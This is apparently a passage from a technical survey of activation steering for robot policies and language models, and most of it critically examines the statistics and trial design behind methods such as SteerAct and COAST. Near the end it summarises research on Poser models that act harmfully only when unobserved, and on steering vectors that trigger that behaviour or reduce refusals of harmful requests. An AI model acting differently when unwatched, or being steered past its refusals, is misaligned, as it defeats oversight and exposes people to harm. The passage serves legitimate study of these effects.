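| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 69.0% | 71.4% | 77.7% | 70.9% |
| RoboTwin, Fast-WAM | 69.3% | 74.0% | 78.6% | 77.1% |
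| DexJoCo, π0.5 | 62.3% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 66.6% |
| DexJoCo, Fast-WAM | 23.3% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 24.1% |

SteerAct raised success by about 9 percentage points in three of the four settings and by 3.4 in the fourth. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the larger gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. SteerAct improved 34 of the 36 combinations of task and policy. The exceptions were Fast-WAM's success at clicking a mouse, which fell from 7% to 5%, and a two-handed Tower of Hanoi task, which stayed at zero. Many of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance, but only about half of the combinations would have improved if steering had no effect.

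Every simulated success rate in the paper is a whole percentage, although with 200 rollouts about half of them should end in .5. Zhou and colleagues probably rounded the rates. If each rate instead came from only 100 rollouts, the gain for Fast-WAM on DexJoCo would no longer be statistically significant, but the other three gains still would be.

DrVLA, the feature-steering method of Swann and colleagues, gained 2 to 5 points. The positive-only version of COAST stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered policy. Zhou and colleagues also report a gain on a physical robot. They did not fine-tune either policy on the 24 rollouts or try different instructions, so their results don't show whether SteerAct uses this data better than other methods would.

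The choice of where to steer made a large difference for π0.5. On RoboTwin, steering the action expert raised π0.5's success rate by less than 2 points, while the usual version of SteerAct raised it by almost 9. SteerAct adds only 16 milliseconds to the 208 that π0.5 needs for each decision.

### Whether the chosen feature matters

The method keeps most of its gain on RoboTwin without the search for a signed strength. When Zhou and colleagues kept the gates but fixed the strength, π0.5 reached 75.8% at a strength of 1 and 75.7% at a strength of 2, compared with 77.7% for the full method. Both differences are about 1.3 standard errors, so the search may add nothing.

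A fixed strength of 1 raised the success rate on eight of the nine tasks. This is surprising because the selection score treats successes and failures alike, so it could as easily choose a feature that should be lowered as one that should be raised. If raising the chosen feature were the wrong correction on half of the tasks, a fixed positive strength should have lowered the success rate on about half of them.

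One possible explanation is that a robot heading for failure benefits from almost any disturbance, for example by being knocked out of a position where its arm was stuck. Testing random directions with the same gates and strengths could rule this out, but Zhou and colleagues report no such test.

Their comparison of descriptors provides some evidence against this explanation. They kept the original support gate but replaced the order patterns with other summaries of the feature's activity. Statistics on activation size gave 71.1%, statistics on changes between decisions gave 70.0%, and the best alternative, a measure of repeated fluctuations, gave 73.9%. These versions also disturbed the policy only some of the time, but they helped much less. However, they may have steered at different moments or by different amounts, so the comparison cannot replace a test with random directions.

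Steering more than one feature may help slightly. Success rose to 79.6% with the two highest-scoring features and to 80.0% with four, but neither result is at least two standard errors above the one-feature result.

### More rollouts and stability

Zhou and colleagues repeated the RoboTwin test for π0.5 with different numbers of labelled rollouts per task. The last column shows one of the nine tasks.

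| Labelled rollouts per task | Average success | Putting bottles in a dustbin |
|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 69.0% | 74% |
| 12 | 73.6% | 77% |
| 24 | 77.7% | 88% |
| 48 | 77.3% | 79% |
| 96 | 77.3% | 74% |

Twelve rollouts were enough for about half of the gain. The average levelled off at 24 rollouts, and differences beyond that are well within what chance could produce. In a separate test that counted only successful rollouts, the average was 74.4% with 8 successes, 77.6% with 24 and 77.9% with 48.

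Results on individual tasks were less stable than the average. On the dustbin task, SteerAct added 14 points with 24 rollouts but nothing with 96. The gap is more than three standard errors, though a gap that large is less surprising when picking out one task from nine. SteerAct may have selected different features from the two sets of rollouts. With only one reported result for each number of rollouts, it is unclear how often this happens.

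### Steering with and without the gates

To test the gates, Zhou and colleagues steered π0.5 on eight tasks from VLABench, a benchmark where the unsteered policy usually fails. Each average covers 1,600 rollouts.

| Setting | Average success |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 23.6% |
| No gates | 22.4% |
| Failure gate only | 23.1% |
| Support gate only | 29.9% |
| Both gates | 36.1% |
| Steering starts after 10 decisions | 24.6% |
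| Steering starts after 20 decisions | 24.9% |

Steering without gates scored 1.25 points lower on average than not steering, a difference of less than one standard error. This is better evidence that constant steering didn't help than that it did harm. The effects on individual tasks were larger. Without gates, steering lowered success on a fruit task from 33% to 19% but raised it on a drinks task from 15% to 24%. With both gates, success improved on all eight tasks, reaching 44% on the fruit task and 39% on the drinks task.

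The support gate contributed more than the failure gate. Its benefit cannot come only from waiting, because delaying steering by 10 or 20 decisions added about one point. It also blocks steering when the feature's history does not resemble the stored rollouts, where the comparison with successes is a poor basis for choosing an edit. The failure gate prevents some interference with runs already going well.

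Zhou and colleagues note that these tests do not establish why timing matters. A feature may need correction during one phase of a task, such as grasping, or in particular situations that can occur at any time. Comparing edits made in similar situations but at different phases could separate these possibilities.

### The data behind the 24 rollouts

Besides the 24 labelled rollouts, the method uses 500 demonstrations of each task to train the policy and a pool of rollouts from several tasks to train the autoencoder. If that pool covered all nine tasks of one benchmark, it held 216 rollouts.

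Some tasks may have required more than 24 rollouts. Fast-WAM folded a pair of glasses in only 4% of unsteered runs, so collecting the two required successes would take about 50 runs on average. On the Tower of Hanoi task, it failed all 200 unsteered test runs, so two successes in 24 rollouts would be very unlikely. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they met the requirement on these tasks.

### Using demonstrations to choose what to fine-tune

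A few demonstrations can also show which parts of a policy to train. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (Mitra, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Robotic Steering. Despite its name, the method is a form of fine-tuning, because it changes the weights and does not alter activations when the robot runs.

The method selects attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that gather information from other tokens. The language part of π0.5 has 144 heads, 8 in each of its 18 layers. Mitra and colleagues recorded every head's activations on 20 demonstrations by a human operator. For each time step, they found the time steps in the other demonstrations where the head's activations were most similar, and averaged the operator's movements at those steps. If that average is close to the movement in the original time step,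 the head groups together situations that require similar actions. They kept the 20 heads whose averages were closest to the actual movements and trained part of each, along with the feedforward blocks in the same layers.

The experiments covered five tasks on a physical arm, with 40 trials per result. The comparison method, called full-head LoRA, trains all the heads on the same 20 demonstrations.

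| Task | π0, before training | π0, all heads | π0, selected heads | π0.5, before training | π0.5, all heads | π0.5, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put marker in mug | 15% | 75% | 80% | 10% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Press button hard | 0% | 45% | 75% | 0% | 90% | 85% |
| Pick up cube | 35% | 75% | 90% | 20% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Put cube in bowl | 5% | 60% | 85% | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| Push cup to bowl | 0% | 10% | 17.5% | 0% | 20% | 27.5% |
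| Average | 11% | 53% | 69.5% | 6% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Training selected heads beat training all heads by 16.5 points, or about four standard errors, for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. For π0.5 the gap was 7 points, less than two standard errors. π0.5 did slightly worse at pressing the button with selected heads, although Mitra and colleagues write that their method matches or beats training all heads on every task. Their method also trained 96% fewer parameters and took about a fifth less time.

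It is less clear whether the benefit comes from choosing individual heads. Training only the selected heads, without the feedforward blocks, gave 10% success at putting the marker in the mug, the same as π0.5 before training. Training the feedforward blocks as well gave 80%. All the heads in a layer share one feedforward block, so the selection may help mainly by picking which layers to train. The choice of heads does seem to matter, since success was only 15% when they selected heads by how much performance dropped after adding noise to each one, but they did not test a random selection.

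Fine-tuning worked much better for Mitra and colleagues than for Miao and colleagues, who trained each policy only on its own successes. Training on all heads raised average success by 42 points for π0 and 55 for π0.5. SteerAct typically added 9 points, but the gains are not directly comparable because it started with policies already trained on hundreds of demonstrations of each task, while Mitra and colleagues started with policies that could barely do the tasks.

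## Trials on physical robots

Someone has to reset the scene after every run of a physical robot, so physical trials are much smaller than simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues ran 200 test rollouts for each simulated task but only 30 for each physical one, and Miao and colleagues ran 15 per physical task. With so few runs, chance alone can produce large differences.

### What fifteen runs can show

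Suppose a steered robot succeeds in 7 of 15 runs, or 47%. Its true success rate, which it would approach over thousands of runs under the same conditions, may be quite different. A 95% confidence interval contains every true rate p that is close enough to the observed one:

|7/15 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / 15)

If the true success rate is p, the square root is the standard error of the rate measured over 15 runs. The condition holds for values of p from about 25% to 70%, so the robot's true success rate could be anywhere in that range.

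Comparing two conditions is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. The table shows roughly how large a gain must be to reach significance at the 5% level when success rates are near 50%. The last column gives the chance that a trial of that size would detect the gain if steering truly raised the success rate from 30% to 50%.

| Runs per condition | Smallest significant gain | Chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% |
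|---|---|---|
| 15 | 36 points | 20% |
| 30 | 25 points | 35% |
| 45 | 21 points | 49% |
| 90 | 15 points | 79% |

Small trials also tend to exaggerate the gains they detect. A gain of 20 percentage points is three extra successes in 15 runs, which is never statistically significant. If the true gain is 20 points, any significant gain measured in a trial of that size is therefore an overestimate.

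### COAST on three household tasks

Miao and colleagues tested COAST on a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper. COAST rescales activations with a gate fitted to successful and failed rollouts. The tasks were to open a drawer fully, close a microwave until its door latched, and put a toy duck inside a cabinet. A run that only partly completed its task counted as a failure. The researchers steered a version of π0.5 already trained on the DROID recordings, without fine-tuning it on demonstrations of these tasks.

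They report an average gain of 40 percentage points, with the largest gain on the drawer. They plot the success rate for each task but give a figure for only one, 46% for closing the microwave with COAST, which corresponds to 7 successes in 15.

Each condition had 45 runs across the three tasks, so the average gain has a standard error of at most 11 points and a 95% interval no wider than about 19 to 61 points. The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

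The microwave result is weaker evidence on its own. Miao and colleagues fitted that gate with a single successful rollout, which suggests that the unsteered policy rarely managed the task. Suppose it succeeded once in 15 test runs, compared with seven in 15 with steering. If steering had no effect, a random split of the 30 runs into two groups of 15 would divide the eight successes at least this unevenly about 3.5% of the time. The result depends on the outcome of a single run, since one more unsteered success would raise this probability to 11% and one fewer steered success would raise it to 8%.

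The choice of settings could have inflated these gains too, as it probably did in simulation. In describing the physical trials, Miao and colleagues do not explain how they chose the layer, aperture and strength for the arm. They probably did not run a sweep as large as the simulated ones, since 30 settings would take 450 runs per task, but picking the best of even a few settings would make a chance gain more likely.

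The physical comparison also lacked a random gate. Its only baselines were three unsteered models (π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5). Random gates seemed to help on simulated tasks where the policy was weak, so some of the gain on the arm could likewise come from weakening a layer.

### SteerAct on cloth, a ball and a cube

Zhou and colleagues used I2RT's YAM arm to test SteerAct, which adjusts one feature when its recent activity resembles its activity in failed rollouts. The arm had to fold a cloth, move a ping-pong ball and push a cube across a line of tape with a shovel. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 30 demonstrations of each task before steering it.

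The table gives success rates over 30 runs per task, with the number of successes in brackets. DrVLA was the strongest rival method in these trials. The last column gives a 95% interval for the gain of the usual version of SteerAct over the unsteered policy.

| Task | Unsteered | DrVLA | SteerAct in the action expert | SteerAct | Gain, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 33.3% (10) | 40.0% (12) | 36.7% (11) | 53.3% (16) | −5 to +45 points |
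| Moving ball | 40.0% (12) | 56.7% (17) | 43.3% (13) | 63.3% (19) | −1 to +48 points |
| Pushing cube | 20.0% (6) | 23.3% (7) | 20.0% (6) | 40.0% (12) | −3 to +43 points |
| All three | 31.1% (28) | 40.0% (36) | 33.3% (30) | 52.2% (47) | +7 to +35 points |

No single task is conclusive, because the interval for the gain includes zero on all three. Across the three tasks combined, with 90 runs per condition, SteerAct gained 21.1 points over the unsteered policy. Zhou and colleagues report that this gain is 2.9 times its standard error (z = 2.9, p = 0.004). SteerAct's 12.2-point lead over DrVLA was not significant (z = 1.6, p = 0.10), and DrVLA's 9-point gain over the unsteered policy was only about 1.2 standard errors.

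The gain on the arm is more than twice the roughly 9 points that SteerAct added for π0.5 in the main simulated tests. But the interval extends down to 7 points, so the trials do not show that the method works better on physical robots than in simulation. Steering the action expert instead left the success rate almost unchanged on the arm, as it did for π0.5 on the simulated RoboTwin tasks.

The interval also accounts only for the noise in the test runs. Zhou and colleagues report one fit per physical task, and fitting to different rollouts could change the results considerably, as it did on the simulated dustbin task.

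The 24 rollouts require nearly as many robot runs as the 30 demonstrations used for training. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether 24 more demonstrations would have improved the policy by as much. Rollouts are easier to collect than demonstrations, however, because they don't need a skilled operator, only someone to reset the scene and record the outcome.

### Order, operators and starting positions

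These intervals assume that the edit is the only systematic difference between the conditions. Three features of a physical trial can make this false:

- **Order.** If all the unsteered runs come first, a change in the lighting, a bumped camera or wear on the gripper may affect only one condition. Alternating the conditions, or choosing one at random before each run, spreads such changes over both.
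- **The operator's knowledge.** An operator who knows that steering is on may place the object slightly more favourably, stop a failing run later or judge a borderline result more leniently.
- **Starting positions.** A cube placed a few centimetres closer may be much easier to push. Running both conditions from the same marked positions removes this difference.

Zhou and colleagues report none of these details for their physical trials. They mention matched starting scenes only for pairs of simulated runs, which they chose to show steering turning failures into successes. Miao and colleagues describe the hardware and the success criteria, but their account of the physical trials omits the order of the runs, what the operator knew and whether starting positions matched.

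Even a modest bias would weaken this result. If better starting positions had given SteerAct a 10-point advantage, the remaining gain would be about 11 points, or 1.5 standard errors. Lenient scoring could affect the cloth task most, because Zhou and colleagues don't say when a cloth counts as folded. It is easier to judge whether a microwave door has latched.

The version of SteerAct that edits the action expert succeeded in 30 of 90 runs, compared with 28 without steering. This is a partial check on the trials, because this version should have improved too if operators had favoured every steered condition or the robot had worked better whenever steering was on. But it would not reveal a bias towards the version that operators expected to do better, or a change between the days when they tested the two versions.

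Rollouts used for fitting create another ordering problem, because steering cannot begin until they are complete. If researchers also use them as the unsteered baseline, every unsteered run comes before every steered one. Some of COAST's simulated baselines seem to have come from the fitting rollouts. In a simulator this mainly adds noise, but on a physical arm the setup may change between the unsteered and steered runs. Miao and colleagues do not say which runs they used for the physical baseline.

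A gain from retrying can also be mistaken for an effect of steering. In the navigation trials where the edit was applied only after a failure, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. If attempts were independent, a second unsteered attempt after every failure would have raised success to about 61%.

Matched starts would also show whether steering causes failures. Suppose steering raises the number of successes by 8 over 30 starting positions. It may have turned 8 failures into successes and caused no new failures, which would be strong evidence that steering helps (p < 0.01). Or it may have turned 14 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures, which would be much weaker evidence (p = 0.12) and would worry anyone who relied on the robot. The physical success rates for COAST and SteerAct do not distinguish between these cases.

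### Changing how a robot moves

Häon and colleagues tried to change how a robot arm moved rather than how often it succeeded. They steered π0-FAST on a UR5 arm by fixing the activity of internal units associated with words such as "low" or "slow". In two tasks, they measured the greatest height reached as the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, and the average distance between consecutive movement commands as it carried a toy seal to a plate. They ran ten rollouts per condition.

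A measurement such as height carries more information per run than a success or failure. If steering had no effect, all ten steered runs would stay lower than all ten unsteered ones in only about one in 185,000 experiments. With success rates near 50%, ten runs per condition could detect only gains of about 44 percentage points or more.

Steering the "low" units produced the lowest paths and steering the "slow" units produced the smallest movements, but steering the "high" and "fast" units left the robot close to its unsteered behaviour. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movements as high and fast. Steering random units had little effect, which is evidence that the choice of units mattered. Adding the descriptive word to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

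In the height test, the steered arm carried the penguin, but in the speed test the robot executed only the unsteered commands while the computer calculated what each steered version would have done from the same images. This design matches the conditions perfectly, so neither the order of the runs nor the operator's expectations can favour one version. But because the robot never moved under the "slow" edit, the test shows only how the edit changes the next command, not a whole run. A robot that moved more slowly would see different images after the first few steps, and the effect could then grow or fade.

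Häon and colleagues do not say in the main text whether they alternated the conditions in the height test, hid them from the operator or matched the starting positions. They also give no success rates there for either task, so it is unclear whether the lower path made the arm more likely to miss the basket.

CLAE, a 2026 method, is also meant to change how robots move. It steers a frozen navigation policy for several quadrotors to alter their speed, formation and exposure to cameras. Speed and the spacing between aircraft can be measured directly, like the height of the UR5's path, so even a short series of flights could reveal a large change in them.

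## One robot-steering method in the hands of rival groups

Miao and colleagues reported that COAST, which rescales activations with conceptors, raised success rates by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on a physical arm. Zhou and colleagues later used COAST as a baseline for SteerAct and found almost no gain in simulation. On their physical robot, the policy did worse with COAST than without it.

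### COAST's results in the SteerAct tests

Each simulated average in the table covers nine tasks with 200 runs each, and the physical average covers three tasks with 30 runs each.

| Tasks and policy | Unsteered | COAST | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 69.0% | 68.4% | −0.6 | −4 to +2 |
| RoboTwin, Fast-WAM | 69.3% | 69.6% | +0.3 | −3 to +3 |
| DexJoCo, π0.5 | 62.3% | 65.3% | +3.0 | 0 to +6 |
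| DexJoCo, Fast-WAM | 23.3% | 23.9% | +0.6 | −2 to +3 |
| Physical robot, π0.5 | 31.1% | 21.1% | −10.0 | −23 to +3 |

Only the gain for π0.5 on DexJoCo comes close to exceeding what chance would produce. It is 1.9 standard errors if all 1,800 runs are pooled, and 2.2 if the error is calculated task by task. With five comparisons, one gain of that size would not be surprising even if COAST had no effect.

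The physical loss is 1.5 standard errors (p = 0.13), so it could also be chance. Most of it comes from pushing a cube, where successes fell from 6 to 0. Successes fell from 10 to 8 in folding cloth and from 12 to 11 in moving a ball. If steering made no difference to the cube task, all six successes would fall in the same condition only about 2.4% of the time. But the chance of a split that uneven on at least one of three tasks is about 7%, so this is weak evidence that COAST did harm.

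With Fast-WAM on RoboTwin, COAST had larger effects on single tasks than on the average. It raised success at opening a microwave from 31% to 52% and lowered success at picking up bottles from 79% to 66%. Across the nine tasks, the changes are much too large to be chance, so COAST did affect this policy, but the gains and losses cancel almost exactly in the average. For π0.5 on RoboTwin, the changes on single tasks are no larger than one would expect by chance.

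Success rose in 20 of the 36 combinations of task and policy, fell in 14 and stayed the same in 2. SteerAct raised success in 34 of the 36.

The two groups' results on physical robots differ by 50 points, or about four standard errors, so chance can't explain the disagreement. In simulation, the gap is just as clear for the partly trained policies on LIBERO and MetaWorld. It is much less clear on RoboCasa, where Miao and colleagues gained about 15 points with a fully trained π0.5. That gain has a standard error of about 6 points and is only about two standard errors above the results for π0.5 in the table. They report the best of several settings, which could account for much of that difference.

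### Starting policies and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their simulated policies on 500 successful demonstrations of each task, while Miao and colleagues stopped training early on two of their three benchmarks. A well-trained policy might make fewer mistakes that steering can fix.

The starting success rates don't support this explanation. π0.5 started at 69% on RoboTwin and also on the ten MetaWorld tasks where COAST added 25 points. In the SteerAct tests, COAST added an average of only 3.5 points on four simulated tasks where π0.5 started below 50%. Fast-WAM on DexJoCo and π0.5 on the physical robot both had plenty of room to improve, but neither did.

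The amount of training could still matter in a way that the success rate doesn't show. Miao and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, having steered Diffusion Policy at five stages of training. The average gain rose from about 7 points at the earliest stage to 16 at the latest, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. But each figure uses the best setting for each task, and they searched more layers at the last stage, so the rise may come partly from the wider search.

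The two groups also shared no benchmarks and only one policy, π0.5. Steering can work on RoboTwin and DexJoCo, since SteerAct gained about 9 points on each with π0.5, but these benchmarks may still suit COAST badly. The published results aren't enough to separate the effect of the benchmarks from the effect of training, because no policy was tested on the same benchmark in both papers.

### Which version of COAST they ran

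Zhou and colleagues write that they tested the "positive-only" variant of COAST, but they describe it as building contrastive conceptors from successful and failed rollouts. In the original method these differ, because the positive-only gate uses no failed rollouts.

If the SteerAct tests used the positive-only gate, that choice would account for about 6 points of the roughly 18-point gap. In the seven simulated comparisons by Miao and colleagues, the global contrastive gate gained an average of 19 points and the positive-only gate 13. In the four simulated settings of the SteerAct tests, COAST gained less than 1 point on average.

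It would also undermine Miao and colleagues' claim that the positive-only gate is a safe default. That claim is based on results from the best of six settings for each task. On RoboTwin, where nobody reports choosing the best of six, success fell in 9 of the 18 combinations of task and policy.

If Zhou and colleagues ran the contrastive gate instead, their results depend on how they coded it. The code printed in the COAST paper can enlarge directions that it should remove, so a gate rebuilt from it could badly distort the activations. This is speculation, but Zhou and colleagues could settle it by releasing their fitted matrices, since a correct gate never enlarges any direction.

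### Layer, aperture and strength

Using COAST requires choosing a layer, an aperture and a strength. Zhou and colleagues don't report their choices or mention any search for good values. This matters because a poor choice can make the edit nearly useless without causing any obvious error.

The aperture sets how much variance a direction needs before the conceptor keeps it. For example, a positive-only gate with an aperture of 0.5 and a strength of 0.3 multiplies a direction with variance 16 by 0.94 and one with variance 1 by 0.76, so the first becomes about 24% larger relative to the second. If another policy's activations are ten times smaller, the same two directions have variances of 0.16 and 0.01. The gate then multiplies them by 0.712 and 0.701, a relative difference of only 1.5%. It shrinks everything by nearly the same factor, and the next layer's rescaling mostly cancels this shrinkage.

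Suitable apertures differ between models. Miao and colleagues' geometric shortcut gave apertures of 0.5 or 1.0 for π0.5 but 0.1 for GR00T. They dropped a strength of 0.5 from the shortcut because it had hurt performance on every benchmark in early trials. An unsuitable aperture could therefore explain the flat result for π0.5 on RoboTwin, and too high a strength could explain losses like the one on the cube task.

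Tuning also inflates the original results, which makes the gap look larger than it is. On RoboCasa, the shortcut reached about 93% of the full search's success rate. That would reduce the gain to roughly 12 points for π0.5 and 11 for GR00T, and even the shortcut picks the best of 7 to 10 combinations. Anyone who uses COAST on a new robot starts without a setting known to work, as Zhou and colleagues probably did, and has to run the robot repeatedly to find one.

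Which part of the network is steered matters too. Miao and colleagues apply COAST to the action expert because they believe the policy loses information there that it already has. With π0.5, the version of SteerAct that edits the action expert gained only 2 points on RoboTwin and 4 on DexJoCo, and neither result is clearly better than COAST's. If Zhou and colleagues also applied COAST to the action expert, much of its weakness with π0.5 may come from that location. This explanation doesn't work for Fast-WAM on RoboTwin, where the action-expert version of SteerAct gained 8 points and COAST gained none.

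### Who had a reason to tune

Researchers know their own method best and have a reason to get the most out of it, but they may stop working on a baseline once it runs. Both papers show signs of this uneven effort, which doesn't require any dishonesty.

Miao and colleagues tuned COAST over more settings than difference-in-means, which also biases their comparison across the layers of Diffusion Policy in COAST's favour. For each layer, they averaged the results from each method's three best settings. These were the best three of the twelve settings tried for COAST, but the only three tried for difference-in-means.

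Zhou and colleagues gave all methods the same fine-tuned checkpoint in each setting, which removes one source of unfairness. But they also compared different locations and ways of summarising a feature on the same nine RoboTwin tasks used for the main results. If those comparisons guided the design of SteerAct, it may have been tuned to RoboTwin in a way that COAST was not. This is less of a concern for DexJoCo and the physical robot.

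Poupart and colleagues also tested COAST against their own method. They chose COAST's strength on separate validation runs, but it still barely changed the route the policy took in their gridworld. The policy's activations at the fork are identical whichever way it goes, so this result does little to explain what happened on robots.

The results most likely differ because selection inflated the original gains and the rival test used a weaker variant with little or no tuning. COAST's lead over random gates on MetaWorld suggests that some of its effect is real, but the published evidence doesn't show how much would remain if someone else applied the method to a new policy.

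### The other baselines vary too

Difference-in-means steering is hardly more consistent. In Miao and colleagues' tests, its average gains ranged from zero to 10 points, and π0.5 gained more than π0-FAST on MetaWorld but less on LIBERO. In the gridworld, it did slightly worse than no steering. Zhou and colleagues left it out, so its gains on robots can't be compared between the two groups.

Steering with sparse autoencoders gained 8 to 17 points as a baseline for COAST, but only 2 to 5 as a baseline in SteerAct's simulated tests. The two baselines used different methods. For COAST, Miao and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each task, kept every feature that passed two filters, and added the average difference between successes and failures. For SteerAct, Zhou and colleagues used DrVLA, which steers individual features. DrVLA's developers reported no success rates, so Zhou and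 colleagues had to make their own choices about how to improve a robot with it. They do not explain how they chose the features or steering strengths.

The two groups ranked the approaches in opposite order. Miao and colleagues found that the global version of COAST beat autoencoder steering in all seven of their comparisons, while Zhou and colleagues found that DrVLA beat COAST in all five of theirs. On the physical robot, DrVLA succeeded in 36 of 90 runs and COAST in 19, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors.

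### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would start every method from the same checkpoints and fit it on the same rollouts. It would also need checkpoints from several stages of training on one benchmark, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the benchmark. Miao and colleagues list released π0.5 checkpoints for LIBERO after 2,000, 3,000 and 9,000 training steps, and Zhou and colleagues link to code for SteerAct. Running COAST and SteerAct on those three checkpoints would show whether COAST's advantage shrinks with training. A second comparison on RoboTwin, with COAST tuned properly, would show whether the result depends on the benchmark.

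Each method should also get the same number of new robot runs for tuning. With 100 runs per task, someone could try ten COAST settings ten times each, or use the same number of runs to tune another method's layers and strengths. Runs used to choose a variant count toward this total. Ideally, each method's developers would choose which settings to try before anyone sees the test results. The chosen setting then gets one separate set of test runs.

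Testing every method on the same scenes makes the comparison more precise. Suppose steering turns 10% of runs from failure to success and 5% from success to failure, raising the success rate by 5 points from about 50%. With 200 separate scenes for each condition, the standard error of that gain is 5 points. Using the same 200 scenes for both conditions lowers the standard error to about 2.7 points, because most scenes have the same outcome with and without steering. For policies that generate movements by denoising, the starting noise should also match.

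Repeated draws of the fitting rollouts would show how much depends on luck in collecting them. If the true gain varies between fits with standard deviation f, and someone makes K fits and divides a fixed number of test runs among them, the standard error of the average gain is

√(f² / K + e²)

where e is the error from the test runs alone. Suppose f is 8 points and e is 5. One fit with 200 test runs then has a standard error of 9.4 points. Five fits with 40 test runs each have a standard error of 6.1, for the same amount of testing. The extra cost is in fitting, which rises from 24 rollouts to 120 per task.

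The test could be small and still settle the main disagreement. With nine tasks and 50 runs per condition, the average gain would have a standard error of about 3 points, not counting variation between fits. That is enough to tell a gain of 13 points from none. The test should include gates with random directions, tuned on the same budget, because Miao and colleagues found that these also appeared to help on tasks where the policy was weak. It should also report how much each edit changed the policy's actions, or hold that constant with a KL budget, as Poupart and colleagues did when they compared PGS with forms of training. An edit that hardly changes the actions needs a different setting, while one that changes them a lot without helping probably uses the wrong direction.

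## Language models steered from one to a few dozen examples

Language models are much cheaper to test than robots, so researchers can try each edit on hundreds of inputs. Steering also has a stronger alternative in language models, because users can often change a chatbot's behavior just by asking in the prompt. A steering method is therefore worth the trouble only if it does something a prompt can't.

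### Fitting a vector to one example

A difference-in-means vector from a single pair contains all the noise of that pair. The alternative is to train the vector. One takes a prompt, a continuation the model should produce and a continuation it should avoid, adds a vector v to the activations at one layer, and computes the loss

loss = − Σ log p(wanted token) − Σ log(1 − p(unwanted token))

Each sum runs over the tokens of one continuation, and each probability depends on the prompt, the earlier tokens and v. The first sum shrinks as the wanted text becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as the unwanted text becomes less likely. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, while the model's weights stay frozen. Policy Gradient Steering uses a similar gradient but takes only one step.

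In the two-number policy from the first section, the activation (1, 2) gives a probability of 0.27 for turning left. If we want the policy to turn left, one step of size 1 on the first sum produces v = (0.73, −0.73) and raises the probability to 0.61. After five steps, the probability is 0.90 and v has a length of 2.3. The loss never reaches zero, so v keeps growing as long as training continues.

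In a language model, a very long vector pushes the activations far outside their usual range and ruins the text. A norm limit prevents this by capping the length of v, for example by shrinking v back to the maximum length whenever a step makes it longer than that. With a maximum of 1, the probability in the example stops at 0.60.

Overfitting is the bigger worry. A vector added to one layer of a mid-sized model may have 4,096 numbers, while a 100-token continuation provides only 100 probabilities to fit. Many vectors can therefore lower the loss equally well, and nothing in the formula favours one that works on other prompts.

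### How far single-example vectors generalise

*One-shot optimized steering vectors mediate safety-relevant behaviors in LLMs* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2025) tests steering vectors optimized on a single example. A companion post, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, describes the results.

Dunefsky and Cohan's clearest success involved Poser, a set of language models that play an AI agent choosing between a harmful action and a harmless one. Half of these models choose the harmful action only when the scenario implies that nobody is watching. Dunefsky and Cohan took one such model and fitted each vector to a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector switched 93.4% of the harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of the harmful choices to harmless ones. Poser's developers had also used only prompts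 on which the model behaved well, but their difference-in-means vector made the model choose harmful actions whether they added or subtracted it.

These percentages are for the best of several vectors, tested on one of Poser's 24 models. Results varied with the training example, although the median vector of length 15 also worked well. Single-example vectors could make a chatbot less likely to refuse harmful requests, but this effect depended heavily on the example.

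Vectors fitted to different examples had very low cosine similarity. Each may still work, because training optimizes a vector to produce the target text, and many directions may do that. Similarity this low between difference-in-means vectors would suggest very imprecise estimates.

Another experiment tested whether steering could suppress self-correction in Gemma 2 2B. When the model starts an answer with a false statement, it usually adds a phrase such as "Just kidding!" and gives the correct facts. Steering removed these phrases from every output, but the model still switched to the correct facts. The loss had acted on the words in the example, not on the broader tendency to self-correct. A difference-in-means vector had the same limitation.

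### One picture against hallucination

Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, applied the idea to vision-language models that describe objects missing from the picture. In the first step of their method, OSGA, they choose the training example by sampling several answers to each question in a pool, scoring the answers for hallucination, and picking the question whose scores vary most. The model has already given both a good and a bad answer to that question, and these serve as the two training texts. The published example is a picture of giraffes on a green hillside. The wanted description mentions two giraffes, and the unwanted one adds an ostrich.

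Shi and colleagues call this procedure self-supervised, but their hallucination score, CHAIR, compares each description with a list of the objects in the picture. Someone therefore has to label the whole pool, even though the fit uses only one example from it.

OSGA uses a soft penalty instead of a norm limit. A text-to-image model generates a new picture from the language model's caption, and OSGA subtracts a scaled encoding of this picture from a scaled encoding of the original. If the caption mentions an ostrich that isn't in the original, the new picture will probably contain one, so the difference points away from the ostrich. Shi and colleagues call this difference the generative anchor, and they add a penalty to the loss for the distance between v and the anchor. They set the penalty's weight so that the penalty stays about as large as the rest of the loss. This works only if the optimiser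 treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the distance cancels out and the anchor has almost no effect.

The table shows results for LLaVA-v1.5. RLAIF-V is a fine-tuned model.

| Method | Descriptions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.0% | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| Anchor computed for each picture, no training | 47.8% | 12.7% | 80.1% |
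| OSGA | 28.8% | 7.7% | 77.3% |
| RLAIF-V | 18.1% | 4.7% | 59.2% |

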